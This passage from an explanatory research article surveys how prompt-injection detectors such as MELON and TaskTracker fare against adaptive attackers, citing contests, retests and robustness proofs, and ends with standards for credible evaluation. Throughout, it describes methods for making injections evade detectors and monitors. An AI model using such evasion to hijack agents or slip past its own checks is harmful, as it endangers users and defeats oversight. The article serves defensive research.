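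- The harm lies in the meaning, so there is nothing to clean. A forged account number on a bill contains no instruction for AgentSentry to delete.

The remedies for these weaknesses can conflict. Heavier cleaning removes more attacks but also changes harmless inputs more, so the defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms. A higher threshold gives the attacker more room to stay below it. Using a separate, well-protected model to write the references may help with the third weakness, but none of these remedies exposes a forged account number.

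### How much the second condition costs the attacker

A check that only blocks inputs can't help an attacker, because any attack that gets past it would also have worked without it. But the check may block very few of the inputs that make the model misbehave, and the attacker needs only one that passes.

A detection rate from a static test is a poor guide to what share of working attacks can pass the check, because the test covers only attacks that weren't designed to pass it. Even a very small share may be enough for an attacker. If one in 1,000 working attacks passes, an attacker who generates working attacks at random has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance in 3,000. An attacker who learns from each rejection should need fewer tries.

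In a 2017 study, He and colleagues measured how much images had to change to evade a combination of three detectors that other groups had designed separately. One detector examined the picture, another the classifier's inner layers, and the third how unusual the last hidden state was. Making CIFAR-10 pictures pass all three increased the L2 distance from the originals only from 0.11 to 0.18, and the changes were still invisible.

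The detectors often missed the same pictures. Pictures made to pass the inner-layer detector alone also passed the last-layer detector 92% of the time and the picture detector 51% of the time. Pictures made to pass the last-layer detector passed the other two less often, 21% and 18% of the time.

He and colleagues also attacked a group of digit classifiers, most of them trained on only some of the digits. To succeed, an attack had to make every classifier whose training included the chosen wrong label predict that label. The attack succeeded on every image, changing it by 2.50 on average, compared with 1.38 for a single classifier.

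### Random references and weak searches

A defender can also choose the reference at random, for example by picking one of several cleaning methods for each input. The attacker then can't calculate the drift in advance and has to find an input that passes the check against most of the possible references. This stops attacks that depend on the details of one reference, and it may have little downside for the defender. Zhu and colleagues tried MELON with five neutral prompts, including requests to check grammar and to translate. The success rate of their strongest static attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%.

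But choosing the reference at random also gives a persistent attacker more chances. Suppose an input passes 30% of the possible references. If the attacker can send it five times, it gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The defender could compare each input with three random references and block it if any comparison raises an alarm. If the results were independent, the chance of passing would fall to 0.3³ = 2.7% per attempt, but harmless inputs would also have three chances to cause a false alarm.

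Random defences are also hard to test. When an attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the randomness may have disrupted the attacker's search, and the failure alone doesn't show which. For example, random image resizing looked much stronger until Uesato and colleagues defeated it by optimising the attack over fresh random draws.

A search for an attack can also look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack Data Sentinel, a detector that gives a model suspicious text and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the model fails, the detector concludes that the text has changed the model's behaviour. The attacking model's early attempts all scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the detector. Researchers who had stopped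 earlier could have reported that the defence was robust.

### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr's argument that a robust image detector implies a robust classifier also covers imperfect detectors. Here, a detector handles a picture x up to distance ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every altered picture within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. If a detector fails to handle a share β of pictures, a defender can use it to build a classifier that never rejects a picture and fails on at most the same share when attackers change pictures by up to ε/2.

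When the detector rejects a picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the picture for one that the detector accepts, and guesses if there is none.

To see why this works, suppose the classifier gives the wrong label to x̂, an altered picture within ε/2 of the clean picture x. One of three things must have happened:

- The detector accepted x̂ with a wrong label.
- The detector accepted a neighbour x′ with a wrong label. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x.
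- The detector rejected everything within ε/2 of x̂. This includes x, so it rejected the clean picture.

In all three cases, the detector had already failed on x. The classifier therefore fails only on pictures that the detector didn't handle.

The distance halves because the classifier's search can move up to ε/2 further from the clean picture than the attacker did. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. With unlimited computing time, detection is therefore easier than classification only by a factor of two in distance.

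The best guaranteed results that Tramèr found fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. Results from ordinary tests often didn't fit. For example, the published figures for feature squeezing on ImageNet implied a classifier with at least 67% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5, while the best existing classifier had 54%.

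The theorem's main limit is that the search is impractical, so a practical detector could exist even if no practical robust classifier did. Tramèr replies that researchers don't know how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. The evidence suggests that classifiers lack robustness because they have too little training data, and building a classifier from a detector takes no more data than the detector needed. An implausibly high detection rate is therefore a good reason to suspect the detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector fails.

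The argument doesn't transfer directly to chat models. It requires a measure of distance and a correct label that stays the same for all nearby inputs, but changing one word in a prompt can change what a good answer is. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a 2024 analysis of attacks and defences, cites a later proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some generative tasks, detecting an attack is strictly harder than correcting the model's output. Detection may therefore not have even the small advantage for text that it has for images.

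### A public contest against TaskTracker

A public contest tested TaskTracker, which measures how outside text changes a model's hidden state, against attackers who knew about it. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it by email. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the assistant sent the required content to the required address.

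The organisers explained how each defence worked and told participants which of these steps each submission had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Participants could not see the assistant's hidden states, so they could not calculate the drift. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases, the first from December 2024 to February 2025 and the second in March and April 2025.

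Besides TaskTracker, the contest included three other defenses: Microsoft's text classifier Prompt Shields; a language model that checked emails for injections; and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the assistant can tell it from instructions. Some levels combined all four.

The second column below gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded, among those that tried the most complex task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The third gives the share of teams that eventually succeeded, averaged over all tasks. For the last two columns, the organisers later ran the detectors on every submission that made the assistant send an email, whichever defence it targeted.

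| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | First-phase attacks detected | Second-phase attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| All four together | 16.6% | – | – | – |

TaskTracker was harder to beat than the text classifier but easier than the judge. The differences in the number of attempts are uncertain because teams varied greatly and some practised on one defence before moving to another.

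A newer TaskTracker that used Phi-4 detected 99.8% of the second-phase attacks when the organisers replayed them. During the contest, though, at least 13 teams still beat it on the simplest task with Phi-3 as the assistant, and at least three did so with GPT-4o-mini.

The contest also suggests that hiding an attack can weaken it. In the first phase, about 19% of detected emails made the assistant send a message, compared with 4% of undetected ones. Part of this gap has other causes, because the undetected group includes harmless test messages and every email sent to a level protected only by spotlighting, which doesn't flag anything.

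In the second phase, no team beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. We can't credit this to TaskTracker alone, because the organisers also updated Prompt Shields, revised the judge's instructions, added new instructions for the assistant, removed special tokens from emails and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The second phase was also shorter, drew fewer submissions and used only two of the four tasks.

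The attacks also changed between phases. The original Prompt Shields detected far fewer of the second-phase attacks than of the first-phase ones, while the original TaskTracker detected more. Attacks can therefore become harder for one detector to catch and easier for another, though the contest results don't explain why.

Combining defences raised the rate of false alarms. On 1,000 real workplace emails from Enron, Prompt Shields flagged none, the judge flagged 5.0%, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%. Together, the detectors flagged 10%.

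Attackers with access to the hidden states could do much better than the contestants. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a 2026 study of refusal in language models, describes a search aimed directly at one hidden-state detector. The detector had flagged every harmful prompt before the search and flagged none afterwards. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same as without a defence. The attack barely changed the score of another detector that combined the tokens' scores differently. Neither detector uses a reference input, but the result is a good reason to test TaskTracker in the same way.

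### The retest of MELON

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in the original papers, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

Few of the 12 defenses used anything like a reference. MELON was the only one that compared two runs on the same outside text. Data Sentinel used a similar check, comparing the model's output on a test task with a known answer. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the trained attacker bypassed it in every case. None of the 12 compared hidden states with those from a clean input, so the results are direct evidence only about output checks.

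Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search. A language model proposed an injection, the system scored the result, and the model used the most promising attempts to write new ones. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table's last column is the median number of queries before the first success, counting only cases where the search succeeded.

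| Model | Static attack on MELON | Adaptive attack without a defence | Adaptive attack on MELON | Queries without a defence → with MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% | 89% | 13 → 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 71% | 58 → 110 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23% | 100% | 95% | 14 → 13 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 0% | 96% | 84% | 37 → 77 |

MELON stopped every static attack on three of the four models, but reduced the success of adaptive attacks by only 4 to 12 percentage points. It also slowed the attacker's search on three of the models, though 110 queries is still few for an automated attacker.

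In Zhu and colleagues' original tests on Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average. In the retest, which used a different selection of cases, even static attacks succeeded much more often.

Keeping MELON's method secret would not have been enough to stop the attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker with full knowledge of MELON searched for such injections deliberately and succeeded 95% of the time.

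Such injections break the main assumption behind MELON's proof, that the expected similarity μ_V of hijacked actions is above the threshold θ. Adding more masked runs then makes the detector miss the attack more reliably, because the average similarity settles closer to μ_V.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On one AgentDojo task, they compared the share of submissions that succeeded with and without MELON. With MELON, the share fell in five of six model settings, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on. It rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, for GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Most attempts against MELON failed, but the participants could try repeatedly and still produced 69 successful injections.

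People also found attacks that the automated search missed. Results for both were available in 29 settings, covering several defences and models. The search succeeded in 69% of these settings, while every setting had at least one participant who succeeded. This comparison favours the participants, since hundreds of people could make separate attempts while the search ran only once per setting.

### Newer tests from 2026

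*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) retested MELON with six automated attacks that learned from the agent's behaviour. The table shows average attack success rates. RETA, the paper's own defence, trains the model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
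|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

MELON kept some of its protection on Qwen but none on Llama, where adaptive attacks succeeded about as often with it as without it. The static and adaptive columns cover different cases, 420 for static attacks and 40 for adaptive ones.

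The attacks in this test were probably weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. The adaptive attacks on undefended Llama succeeded only 14.2% of the time, even though He, Wang and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. RETA's low attack success rates are promising, but a stronger search might raise them considerably.

AttriGuard keeps the user's request in both runs, so an attacker can't write an injection that tells them apart by checking whether the request is missing. But an attacker could still target the model that rewrites the outside text, so the defence needs the same kind of independent test that MELON received.

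A system can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless. *MINE* (2026) introduces a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents before a model answers questions about them. The paper also tests other defences against an attack designed to get past this filter. MELON kept the attack success rate low, but the model answered only 9.8% of questions correctly on one dataset and 0.9% on another, because MELON threw away the text that contained the answers. With *MINE*, accuracy on these datasets was 85.5% and 65.1%, and attacks succeeded 4.8% and 23.2% of the time.

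The attacker's budget matters as well, because a test with a small budget can make a model look much safer than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested how well current models resist injections. The most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

Some defenders now enforce rules outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations that had to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

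A filter like this works when a defender can specify exactly what must not leave the system, which is rarely possible for harmful advice or a misleading summary. Other defences outside the model limit which actions an agent may take. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks, as they did with the earlier detectors.

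### What a credible evaluation must report

An evaluation can show that a defence is broken, but surviving an attack doesn't prove that it is secure. Readers can judge how much a failed attack means only if the researchers report how hard they tried. For a defence that uses a reference, a credible evaluation should cover the following:

- **What the attacker knew and could access.** The report should say whether the attacker knew how the defence makes the reference, what the threshold was, and whether hidden states were visible. If the defence is random, the attack should target its average behaviour over fresh draws.
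- **How the attack targeted the check.** The search should pursue both the unwanted behaviour and a passing score, and should try to mislead any model that writes the reference.
- **How the same search performs without the defence.** If it fails there too, it is too weak to reveal much about the defence. Shah and colleagues, for example, also reported attack success against the undefended models.
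- **The budget and how success changes with it.** Researchers should report the number of queries, restarts and human participants, and continue until more effort stops helping. They should also distinguish the share of attempts that succeed from the share of cases in which any attempt succeeds.
- **The cost to ordinary users.** This includes the false positive rate on realistic harmless inputs, and how many tasks the system completes with and without an attack. A defence that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.
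- **The number of cases and the method of judging them.** With no successes in 40 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%. People should also check a sample of the results, because Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving a real attack.

Researchers should also release the defence in a form that others can attack. Participants in both contests found attacks against defences that had performed well in their developers' own tests.
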